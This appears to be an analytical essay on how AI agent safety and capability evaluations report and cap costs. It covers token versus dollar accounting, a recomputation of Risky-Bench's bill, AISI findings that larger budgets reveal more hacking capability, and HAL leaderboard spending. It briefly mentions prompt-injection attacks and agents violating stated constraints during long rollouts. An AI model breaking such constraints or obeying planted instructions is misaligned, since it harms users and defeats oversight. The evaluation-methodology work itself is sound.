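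The reported dollar cost doesn't include the damage an agent's failures could do. In the leaderboard paper, Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card details. A chart of accuracy against cost doesn't distinguish between these failures.

The frontier also needs adjusting for safety. Kapoor and colleagues start the leaderboard's frontiers from the option of deploying no agent, which solves no tasks and costs nothing. If a chart measured only the absence of harm, that option would get a perfect score at no cost, and any agent could at best match it. Evaluators should therefore plot the share of rollouts that both finish the task and stay safe.

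Some buyers also can't use mixtures. If A leaked data in 5% of tasks and D never did, the 40–60 mixture would leak in 2%, which is too many for a bank that can't accept any leaks. For such buyers, the simpler frontier, which keeps B, is better.

Funders need to know how much it costs to repeat a safety test, a point that follows closely from the EvalEval Coalition's argument. Some safety researchers already publish relevant figures. For instance, *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) explores many possible courses of action for each prompt, calculates the share that a judge considers safe, and reports how much compute the method uses alongside its findings.

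Readers comparing two models need to know whether both had similar resources. The argument about retries applies most clearly to tests of dangerous capabilities. An agent trying to trigger a flaw in a router can often tell when an attempt has failed and try again, so a model with a smaller budget may look less dangerous than it is. An assistant that has just obeyed a planted instruction usually gets no sign that it has failed, so extra attempts would not help it in the same way.

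Dollars answer this question only roughly, because the same sum buys far more tokens on a cheap model than on an expensive one.

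## The case for publishing tokens and machine time instead of dollars

The dollar cost of running a model is its token use multiplied by the price per token, and that price can change while the agent stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues note in the leaderboard paper that the price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release. A run that cost $100 at launch would now cost $20, with the same tokens, actions and safety score. Comparing the old figure with another model's current one would make o3 look five times as expensive as it is.

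Some researchers therefore prefer to publish how many tokens the models use and how many hours the machines hosting the sandboxes run. Ye and colleagues, for example, report tokens per question alongside their spending, as a "model-agnostic proxy" for computation.

### One rollout, several prices

Dollar totals can leave out the work done by free models. ReproBench reports a total cost of $329, which counts its two free models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.5, as $0. By the paper's averages, these two models used 457 million of the 1.19 billion tokens (38%) and about 45% of the 88.9 hours of running time.

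Dollar figures have the same problem when evaluators run models on their own hardware. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents against a live clock, lists Open-Jev-2B, a small local model, at an average of 18.4 million input tokens per task run and $0 in fees. GPT-6.1-sol used about 225,000 input tokens and cost $0.51. The paper states that the $0 excludes the cost of local computing, so it can't be compared with the $0.51.

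Even for a paid model, "cost" may mean the invoice or an estimate at list prices. An evaluator with donated credits or a negotiated discount pays less than the list price, and outsiders usually can't see how much less. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can match published scientific results, uses list prices with each provider's cache rates and excludes temporary promotions and batch discounts. This makes its estimates easier to compare, but they may differ from what anyone paid.

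Cached input leaves room for further disagreement. Suppose an agent sends a million input tokens to a model that charges $1 per million, and 95% of them are cache reads at a tenth of the price. Ignoring any surcharge for cache writes, the input costs 14.5 cents. Evaluators could report quite different amounts for it:

- Li and colleagues, in their study of whether longer runs help agents, charge all input at the full price because they can't be sure how each provider's cache behaved. Their method gives $1.00. The leaderboard's accounts for one coding scaffold, SWE-Agent, also ignore cache discounts.
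- *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of long computer-use tasks, assumes that 90% of input comes from the cache. With the same prices, that gives 19 cents.

The highest figure is almost seven times the real cost, although the tokens and list prices are the same.

### How the unit changes the ranking

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 is on the frontier of accuracy against tokens in three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the frontier of accuracy against dollars in only one. Its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's, and its output tokens cost 7.5 times as much. A large enough price cut could put Opus 4.1 on more of the dollar frontiers without anyone running a new test.

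ReproBench shows the same effect in a test of dangerous capabilities. Each score below takes a model's best of three attempts at each flaw and averages these across all flaws. A higher score means the model got closer to triggering real security flaws. The costs and token counts are averages per logged rollout. The frontiers here follow the simpler rule, which ignores mixtures of models.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Cost | Tokens (millions) | On dollar frontier | On token frontier |
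|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | $1.62 | 4.91 | Yes | Yes |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 52.9 | $0.00 | 3.14 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 | $1.92 | 4.18 | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | $1.25 | 1.24 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.6 | $0.00 | 2.30 | No | No |

GPT-5.5 used the fewest tokens, which puts it on the token frontier, but it is off the dollar frontier only because MiMo was free. If MiMo's provider charged more than about 40 cents per million tokens on average, a MiMo rollout would cost more than $1.25 and GPT-5.5 would join the dollar frontier.

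Attackers can use MiMo for free while the offer lasts, so estimates of what attacks cost today should still count it as free, but comparisons of how efficiently the models work should not.

Models with similar token use can also have very different bills. In *NatureBench*, Kimi K2.6 averaged 13.3 million input tokens per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 11.3 million, with similar amounts of output. Kimi's estimated cost was $12.99, about 87 times DeepSeek's $0.15.

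Per-token prices alone can also be misleading. In *RecreationWorld*, GPT-6 Astra had higher prices per token than Claude Opus 5 but a lower estimated cost on every platform, because it used fewer tokens.

Arena, which ranks models partly by users' votes, shows separate frontiers for dollars per task and output tokens per task. Output tokens are a narrow measure, since they may be a small part of the bill when an agent repeatedly sends a long history.

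### What token counts leave out

Tokens are not a standard unit either. Each model uses a tokenizer to cut text into tokens, and two tokenizers may cut the same email into different numbers of tokens. Providers also follow different rules about what to count. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, therefore compares token use only within a model, for instance between a full history and a summarized one.

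Logs can also be incomplete. Ye and colleagues include cached tokens only where their logs contain them. In the earlier 40-step example, 858,000 of the 900,000 input tokens were cache reads, so a log that omitted them would show only 42,000. *NatureBench* had to estimate output for several models because the logs undercounted it. It used the length of the text, at four characters per token.

The amount of computation behind a token also varies. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. *The World Won't Wait* includes two versions of the StartLux model, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The larger one used 13% fewer input tokens but did almost six times as much arithmetic, assuming both use all their parameters for every token. A ranking by tokens would make the larger model look more efficient, and a ranking by API fees would show both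 at $0.

Tokens from the same model can take different amounts of computation. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default serve a model with 4-bit numbers on one call and 8-bit numbers on the next. Lower precision usually reduces the computation per token, but it can also change the answers. Evaluators therefore need to record the provider and, if known, the precision, as well as the model's name.

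Token counts leave out sandbox compute, so proponents of this view also want evaluators to report machine time. In the email example, moving from mocked tools to a virtual machine nearly doubled the cost without using more tokens. Machine hours mean little without a description of the machine, and the number of hours can depend on how the evaluator ran the test. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timings vary with network delays, server load and machine startup time, because they ran hundreds of rollouts in parallel. Running them one at a time would have given cleaner timings but taken weeks.

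### Recomputing the Risky-Bench bill

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents that order food, book services in shops and arrange travel. It measured how often an agent broke a safety rule after an attack, such as planting instructions in a product description or tampering with the agent's memory.

The paper puts the total API cost at about $1,500 and gives enough detail to check it. For each agent, the researchers ran about 1,000 rollouts averaging 20 turns. (The benchmark has 750 tasks; the other rollouts probably come from the 250 food-delivery tasks, which they repeated with a different model playing the customer.) They estimate 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens per agent, and they list each model's prices. Each agent's cost should therefore be 100 times the input price per million tokens plus 50 times the output price per million.

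| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Published cost | Recomputed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $250 | $200.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $400 | $875.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $500 | $1,050.00 |
| Qwen-Plus | $0.40 | $1.20 | $100 | $100.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 | $50 | $49.00 |
| Kimi K2 | $0.14 | $2.30 | $150 | $129.00 |
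| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | $0.11 | $0.29 | $50 | $25.50 |
| Total | | | $1,500 | $2,428.50 |

The published rows add up to $1,500, so the discrepancy is in the individual rows. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 together come out $1,025 higher than published, while the other five come out $96.50 lower in total. Every published cost is a multiple of $50, so rounding may explain most of the small differences, but not the two large ones.

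Cache discounts can't explain the published costs either, because they only reduce the price of input. At the listed prices, output alone would cost $700 for GPT-4.1 and $750 for Claude Haiku 4.5, each more than the published cost of its entire row.

Lower output could explain the two rows. With 100 million input tokens, GPT-4.1 would reach $400 with 16 million output tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would reach $500 with 13 million. The estimate of 50 million output tokens looks high for these agents, since it implies 2,500 per turn, whereas the models in ReproBench wrote about 470 per message. But the same reduction would make most of the other rows too low. Qwen-Plus, for example, needs the full 50 million to reach its published $100. The models may have produced very different amounts of output, which a single estimate for all seven would hide.

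Half-price batch processing would bring the two rows to $437.50 and $525, which is fairly close. But Zheng and colleagues don't mention using it, and it suits agents poorly because each step must wait for the previous one.

The listed prices may also be wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* gives $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a third of the prices in Risky-Bench. At those rates, the total would be $1,728.50, which is closer to $1,500, but the Haiku row would cost $350, which is below the published $500. The GPT-4.1 row would still be unexplained.

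The differences affect how a buyer would weigh safety against cost. On the food-delivery tasks, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 24% of cases, the lowest rate of the seven, and against Gemini 3 Flash in about 50%. According to the published costs, testing Haiku cost $250 more than testing Gemini. The recomputed difference is $850, or $150 with the lower Haiku prices. All three cost differences come from the same token estimate.

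The total also appears to cover only the agents' tokens. GPT-4.1 played the customer and judged every rollout, and Claude Opus 4.6 repeated both jobs for the delivery tasks. Someone budgeting for a replication would need to add the tokens these two models used.

Readers can find the discrepancy only because Zheng and colleagues published both the token counts and the $1,500 cost. It appears when a reader multiplies the token counts by the prices and compares the result with the stated cost.

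### Repricing from published usage

Publishing the token count and price for each billing class, along with the date of the prices, can answer many of these objections to dollar figures. Readers can then calculate the cost at current prices or at their own negotiated rates. Kapoor and colleagues date their prices to September 24, 2025. The leaderboard's page for AgentHarm, *AgentHarm Benchmark*, also lets readers change the token prices and recalculates the total costs.

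The study of 4,047 agent sessions lists cache reads separately, and readers need that count to work out how a change in their price would affect the agent's bill. If the provider raised the price of cache reads from a tenth of the input price to a quarter, the bill would rise from $164 to about $305.

Token counts also let readers estimate what a free model would cost at market rates, though less precisely if cached and uncached input aren't reported separately. ReproBench's cost table combines the two, so readers pricing MiMo have to guess how much of its input came from the cache. The underlying logs record them separately, and publishing those columns would remove the guess.

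An evaluator can reprice token counts only for the model that produced them. Multiplying Claude Opus 5's token counts by GPT-6 Astra's prices would overstate the cost of GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer tokens on the same tasks. The evaluator has to run another model to find out what it would cost.

Some price rules also depend on individual requests. OpenAI charges more for certain requests with very long inputs. *NatureBench* had to leave out this surcharge because its logs contained only combined totals, not the usage for each request. Recording each request's usage would let evaluators apply such rules, including ones providers introduce later.

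## The case against letting cost limits shape a safety result

Limiting what a safety test may cost can change its score, unlike reporting the cost. Evaluators usually cap each rollout's budget in dollars, tokens, steps or time, and the harness stops the agent when it reaches the cap. The objection is that a safety test should find out what a model can or will do, while a rollout that stops early shows only what the agent did within its budget. A cheap test may therefore make a model look safer than it is. Even so, soaring compute costs are squeezing the researchers who test the most advanced models, and some of them get far less time than before, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

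A tight cost cap tends to make a model look safer, whether the test measures dangerous capability or conduct. A dangerous capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, when a user wants it to. With a small budget, the test understates what a determined user could achieve by paying for more. A conduct test measures whether an agent breaks rules while it works, and a small budget gives the agent fewer chances to break one.

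### Larger budgets in tests of capability

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, describes tests run by AISI and Irregular, a security company. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per rollout and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than usual. AISI used a tool that compacts the history so that such long rollouts would fit into a model's context.

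Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. At the 50-million limit, the average rollout cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

AISI researchers then looked beyond hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks. The agents could submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five times without it. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the range that published evaluations normally use to the highest level tested.

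| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

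The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the starting point was high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of this work, reports an improvement of about 25% on those two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of the improvement came before the table starts.

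McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier data from two hacking tests. On the first, a set of 71 tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also expresses hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the upward trend in horizons among the past year's leading models about 60% steeper. An official relying on results from the smaller budget would underestimate both the danger and how fast it is growing.

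More compute doesn't help everywhere. AISI finds that it helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. When Li and colleagues forced agents to keep working, some lost correct answers they had reached on smaller budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that long rollouts on open-ended tasks made strong early gains but then did worse than several independent attempts. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, higher reasoning effort often failed to raise accuracy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau in every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time.

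A capability test therefore needs a finite budget that is large enough to reach the plateau, where a model stops solving new tasks as its budget rises. Last year's budget may be too small. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has reached that plateau.

### Longer rollouts in tests of conduct

If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, the chance that it breaks a rule at least once is 18% after 20 steps and 63% after 100. In practice, how much a longer test raises that chance depends on whether the risk per step stays constant.

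In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pressed agents over many turns to violate a policy. As the turn budget grew, unsafe completions rose from 5% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 12% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. When the turn limit was raised from 4 to 10 across 180 scenarios, the share judged unsafe rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every rollout had continued to the limit with a constant risk per turn, the share at 10 turns would have been about 76%. Either the risk fell after the first few turns or many rollouts ended early, and in this case the short test caught most of the unsafe behavior.

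Agents can also break safety constraints when nobody is attacking or misleading them. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that violate a constraint stated many turns earlier. GPT-5.5 did this at a rate of 11.5%.

They also prove a condition under which a violation becomes almost certain. Let h₁ be the chance of a violation at the first step, h₂ the chance at the second step if the first was safe, and so on. The chance of getting through n steps safely is:

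**(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)**

If the sum h₁ + h₂ + … grows without limit, this product shrinks to zero. A constant risk of 1% per step has that effect. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves at every step, the sum never exceeds 20%, and the total chance of a violation levels off at about 19% however long the agent works.

A short test may not show whether the risk of a violation stays constant or falls as a rollout continues. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, recommends testing at several rollout lengths and recording the number of steps before the first violation. Evaluators can use those records to estimate the risk at each step.

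### How a stopped rollout enters the score

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) capped spending on each rollout, usually at $2.10. The harness stopped any rollout that exceeded the cap, and it counted as a failure. The agents didn't know their budget. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges that each model attempted three times. Kassianik and colleagues later rescored the same rollouts as if the cap had been $0.80.

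| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The lower cap would have hidden a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's successes but almost none of GPT-5.5's. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, scored 43.9% with or without the lower cap, but only because its original cap was $0.75. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that a larger budget wouldn't raise its score.

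The cap mattered less in a defensive test, where agents investigated records of past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

Counting a stopped rollout as failed makes sense when measuring what the model can do for $2.10, but when measuring what it can do in general, the outcome is unknown. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats rollouts that reach a step limit as censored, a statistical term for cases where observation ended before the outcome. It separates them from rollouts that ended because the agent wrote output the harness couldn't execute.

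In a conduct test, stopping a rollout early can count in the agent's favor. An agent that runs out of budget before it opens a poisoned email hasn't leaked anything, so a judge that looks only for violations will mark it safe. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* similarly counts malformed tool calls as safe because they never reach the environment. Asif and colleagues put rollouts left unresolved by technical failures in a separate "indeterminate" category. Evaluators could do the same with rollouts that hit the budget limit.

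A larger budget doesn't remove every obstacle to measuring capability. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts. Refusing is good conduct, but the score reveals little about the model's hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other conditions may also have changed between the two tests.

### Dollars, tokens, steps or time

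Suppose two agents are equally good at a hacking task and each needs 30 steps. Both start with a 3,000-token prompt and add 1,000 tokens per step. One model charges $4 per million input tokens and the other $0.19. (The example ignores output and caching.)

With a cap of $1, the expensive agent gets 20 steps and fails. The cheap agent finishes at step 30 for about 10 cents and could take up to 100 steps under the same cap. That is only five times as many steps, although its price is 21 times lower, because later steps cost more as the history grows. The test would suggest that only the cheap model is dangerous, but anyone willing to pay $2.10 could get the same result from the expensive one.

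The same cap would make the expensive model look safer in a conduct test, because that model would take fewer steps before reaching it. If both agents worked until the harness stopped them, with a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, the expensive one would break at least one rule in 18% of rollouts and the cheap one in 63%.

A cap of 900,000 tokens would allow both agents 40 steps, and both would succeed. Other caps introduce distortions of their own:

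| Cap | What it holds equal | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Spending | Prices and discounts determine how far each agent gets |
| Tokens | Tokens processed | Tokenizers differ, and repeated history uses up much of the allowance |
| Steps | Number of model calls | One call may hold a short command or a long piece of reasoning |
| Time | Elapsed time | Slow servers and tools reduce the number of steps |

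Time limits are useful for comparing agents with people, but the result can depend on the limit chosen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, where whether agents or human experts look stronger depends on the time budget. McFadyen and colleagues reran any rollout in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes, so that a slow server couldn't cause a failure.

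They also had to convert other caps into tokens to compare benchmarks. TerminalBench's limit of 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro's limit of 250 turns to about 16 million. A high token cap is probably the least misleading of the four for comparing what models can do. A dollar cap suits the narrower question of what someone could achieve with a given sum.

### What an attempt costs a misuser

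That narrower question is also about safety. A harmful capability that costs $10 per attempt is available to far more people than one that costs $100,000, so someone assessing the risk needs to know the price. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that tests with high budgets help assess the risk from well-funded groups, while tests with low budgets help assess misuse by people with fewer resources.

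AISI's figures weaken the case for tight caps, because almost anyone could pay for a $10 rollout. An evaluator who stops at 2 million tokens to save a few dollars is modeling an attacker with less money than most real attackers have. Prices also fall, so a capability that is too expensive for most misusers today may become affordable later.

Evaluating a model costs much more than misusing it. At $10 per rollout, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, but someone misusing the model may need only one success against one target.

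Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, also called cost-of-pass. In its results and AISI's, this figure was high under tight caps because few attempts succeeded. It fell as the caps were raised, then rose again as agents spent money on hopeless attempts. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That budget would be a poor limit for a capability test, since the hardest tasks may need more, but it does indicate what an efficient attacker would pay.

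The published figures need checking before anyone uses them this way. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5 on Cybench. They appear to divide the cost of all three attempts at each challenge ($42.47) by the average number solved in one pass (36.7). The model succeeded in about 110 attempts, so the cost per success was about $0.39. The lowest published figure is $0.42, for GPT-5.6 Sol before verification. That model refused in 106 of its 117 attempts, and those attempts cost almost nothing.

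### Reporting the score as a curve

Evaluators can serve both sides by publishing a curve that shows the score at every budget up to a high cap. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed such curves and argued that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, describes several ways to read a curve. A reader can find the score at a fixed budget, the score where the curve levels off, or the budget needed to reach a given score.

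To draw the curve, evaluators run every rollout to the high cap and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The score at any budget is the share of rollouts that had succeeded by then. Suppose four of five rollouts succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens. The score is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 5 million, 60% at 20 million and 80% at 50 million. A conduct test can instead record how many tokens the agent had used when it first committed a violation.

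One set of rollouts supplies the whole curve, but the low end may be misleading because, as METR points out, an agent might work differently if it knew its budget. An agent told it had only $0.80 might skip some checks and finish within budget, so rescoring a longer rollout at that limit could understate what a person with little money could do. Running a few rollouts with a real low cap that the agent knows about would test this.

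Additional successes cost more at the upper end of the budget. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the total cost of the Cybench attempts from $30.43 to $48.88. The additional $18.45 yielded 12 more successes at $1.54 each, compared with $0.34 each for the first 89. Later gains cost even more in tests like AISI's, where each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the score.

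Evaluators can reduce this cost without lowering the cap. McFadyen and colleagues used a judge to end a rollout once the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. On four of the five benchmarks, at least 92% of rollouts without feedback ended this way, so most never used their full budget.

Another option is to make fewer repeat attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that stops repeating tasks once the estimated score is precise or stable enough. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single success may be the most important finding. The savings would be smaller for tests that plan only a few attempts per task.

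Forecasting the upper end of the curve from rollouts with smaller token budgets would save more, but it is difficult. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the smooth overall curve hides differences between tasks, and that agents tend to solve each task within a narrow range of token budgets. A test whose budget is below that range for the hardest tasks provides little evidence of how many tokens agents would need to solve them. If the curve is still rising at the cap, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

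## What cross-model agent leaderboards have spent and found

The cost of a leaderboard grows with both the number of models and the number of benchmarks it covers. A team led from Princeton University released the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) in October 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts with nine models and nine benchmarks. None of the benchmarks tests safety, but the agents use the same kinds of tools and sandboxes as agents in safety tests, and the published cost records are detailed enough to check.

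### How HAL records costs

To test an agent on HAL, a developer wraps it in a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The agent can run on the developer's computer, in a container, or in a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For the published results, Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual machines at once. The harness deletes each machine afterwards to stop the charges.

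A logging library called Weave records the token counts of every model call and labels the call with its task. The harness then multiplies these counts by each model's prices. A second library, LiteLLM, translates requests into each provider's format, so the same scaffold can use any of the models. Neither library was fully reliable, and one bug in Weave took months to fix even though the HAL team had direct access to its engineers.

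The nine models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team tested o4-mini and the two Claude models at two levels of reasoning effort, making 12 configurations. All nine models came out by August 2025, and the prices date from September 24, 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the dollar figures below are not estimates for a run today.

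### What one run cost

The averages below come from the paper, and the cost per task is each average divided by the number of tasks. The ranges come from the paper's full tables, which include some additional models and scaffolds.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Average run | Average per task | Cheapest and most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyzes scientific data | 102 | $13 | $0.13 | $0.19, $77 |
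| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $49 | $0.98 | $2.00, $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming contest problems | 307 | $79 | $0.26 | $1.46, $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of published papers | 45 | $109 | $2.42 | $2.05, $510 |
| AssistantBench | Researches questions on the web | 33 | $120 | $3.64 | $2.18, $780 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $203 | $3.12 | $0.12, $625 |
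| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes bugs in real software | 50 | $326 | $6.52 | $4.16, $1,790 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using search and other tools | 165 | $368 | $2.23 | $7.80, $1,686 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | $452 | $1.51 | $5.03, $1,610 |

Online Mind2Web had the highest average bill, mainly because it has 300 tasks. A task in SWE-bench Verified Mini cost more than four times as much as one in Online Mind2Web.

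Most of these averages are poor guides to the cost of a typical run because Claude Opus 4.1 raises them. On AssistantBench, two Opus 4.1 runs made up 85% of the spending listed for all 12 configurations, so the average run cost $120 while the median cost $16. The team tested Opus 4.1 on eight benchmarks. Running all eight once, each with its main scaffold, cost about $5,010 with Opus 4.1 and $47 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In total, 20 Opus 4.1 runs cost about $12,000, a third of the spending in the paper's tables.

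The team did not test Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. That estimate probably covers four runs, one for each combination of two scaffolds and two reasoning settings. The team ran those four combinations with Claude Sonnet 4 instead, for a total of $3,760. If Sonnet 4 had the same prices as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.1 cost five times as much per token, and the same runs would have cost about $18,800. Anthropic also limited spending by default to $5,000 a month, even for customers in its highest tier, so an evaluator would have needed special permission or four months to spend $20,000.

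### What the extra money bought

Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the frontier of accuracy against dollar cost only on CORE-Bench Hard, where it reproduced 51.1% of the papers for $412. The best result from a cheaper model on that benchmark was 37.8% for $66. On GAIA, Opus 4.1 answered 28.5% of the questions correctly for $1,307, while o4-mini at low effort answered 47.9% correctly for $81 with the same scaffold.

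Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven of the nine benchmarks, largely because it was cheap. It fixed 24% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified Mini for $4.72, but the best agents fixed 54%.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found that higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. According to the paper's tables, accuracy fell in 17 combinations, stayed the same in 4 and rose in 15. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and Hugging Face repeats this, but that majority includes the 4 ties.

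The result is also limited in scope. For the Claude models, "high" meant an allowance of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean. Most comparisons use a single run of each setting. Higher effort did not always cost more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost on AssistantBench fell from $56 to $16 with high effort, although its accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 13.1%.

The scaffold made a large difference to the bill. The paper's main example is a pair of agents on Online Mind2Web whose costs differ ninefold and whose accuracy differs by about two percentage points. The cheaper one was more accurate. Because the two agents have different models as well as different scaffolds, the pair alone can't show which of the two caused the difference. The paper's tables also contain the other two combinations:

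| | SeeAct scaffold | Browser-Use scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library. Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied the cost by 4.3 with GPT-5 and by 6.4 with Sonnet 4. Switching from GPT-5 to Sonnet 4 multiplied the cost by 1.4 with SeeAct and by 2.1 with Browser-Use. The scaffold therefore accounts for most of the ninefold gap. GPT-5 did better with SeeAct, while Sonnet 4 did better with Browser-Use. An evaluator who tests every model with one scaffold, as in many safety benchmarks, may therefore be measuring how well each model suits that scaffold.

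The team also wrote a general-purpose scaffold that works on several benchmarks. It cost less than a scaffold built for the benchmark in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it was usually less accurate. The general scaffold cost more on ScienceAgentBench. With o4-mini at low effort, it cost $77 and solved 19.6% of the tasks, while the specialized scaffold cost $4 and solved 27.4%.

On SciCode, even the tools added little. A scaffold that simply asks the model for a solution scored 9.2% with o4-mini for $1.74. The best agent with tools, which used o3, got the same score for $111. (With 65 problems, 9.2% is six solved problems, so neither agent was good at the task.)

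### What the $40,000 covers

The $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues describe as the cost "in compute" almost certainly excludes the virtual machines, or includes very little of their cost. The harness calculates costs from tokens, and the cost columns in the paper's tables add up to about $36,700 for 184 runs. The team spent another $1,000 or so on discarded runs, which leaves about $2,300 for rounding, any missing runs and hundreds of machines. They don't report the machines' cost separately.

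Other expenses are probably missing too. The general-purpose scaffold searches Google through a commercial service, whose fees wouldn't appear in a count of model tokens. The team also had GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts to look for shortcuts and errors, but the cost columns exclude this review because they cover only the agents' own runs.

In another respect, the $40,000 is too high, because it leaves out cache discounts for SWE-Agent, the specialized scaffold for SWE-bench Verified Mini. SWE-Agent's 13 runs account for $7,080, or 19% of the spending in the tables. Caching cut the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ReproBench by about 85%, so the real bill for SWE-Agent could be thousands of dollars lower. Leaving out the discounts also exaggerates how much cheaper the general-purpose scaffold was on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

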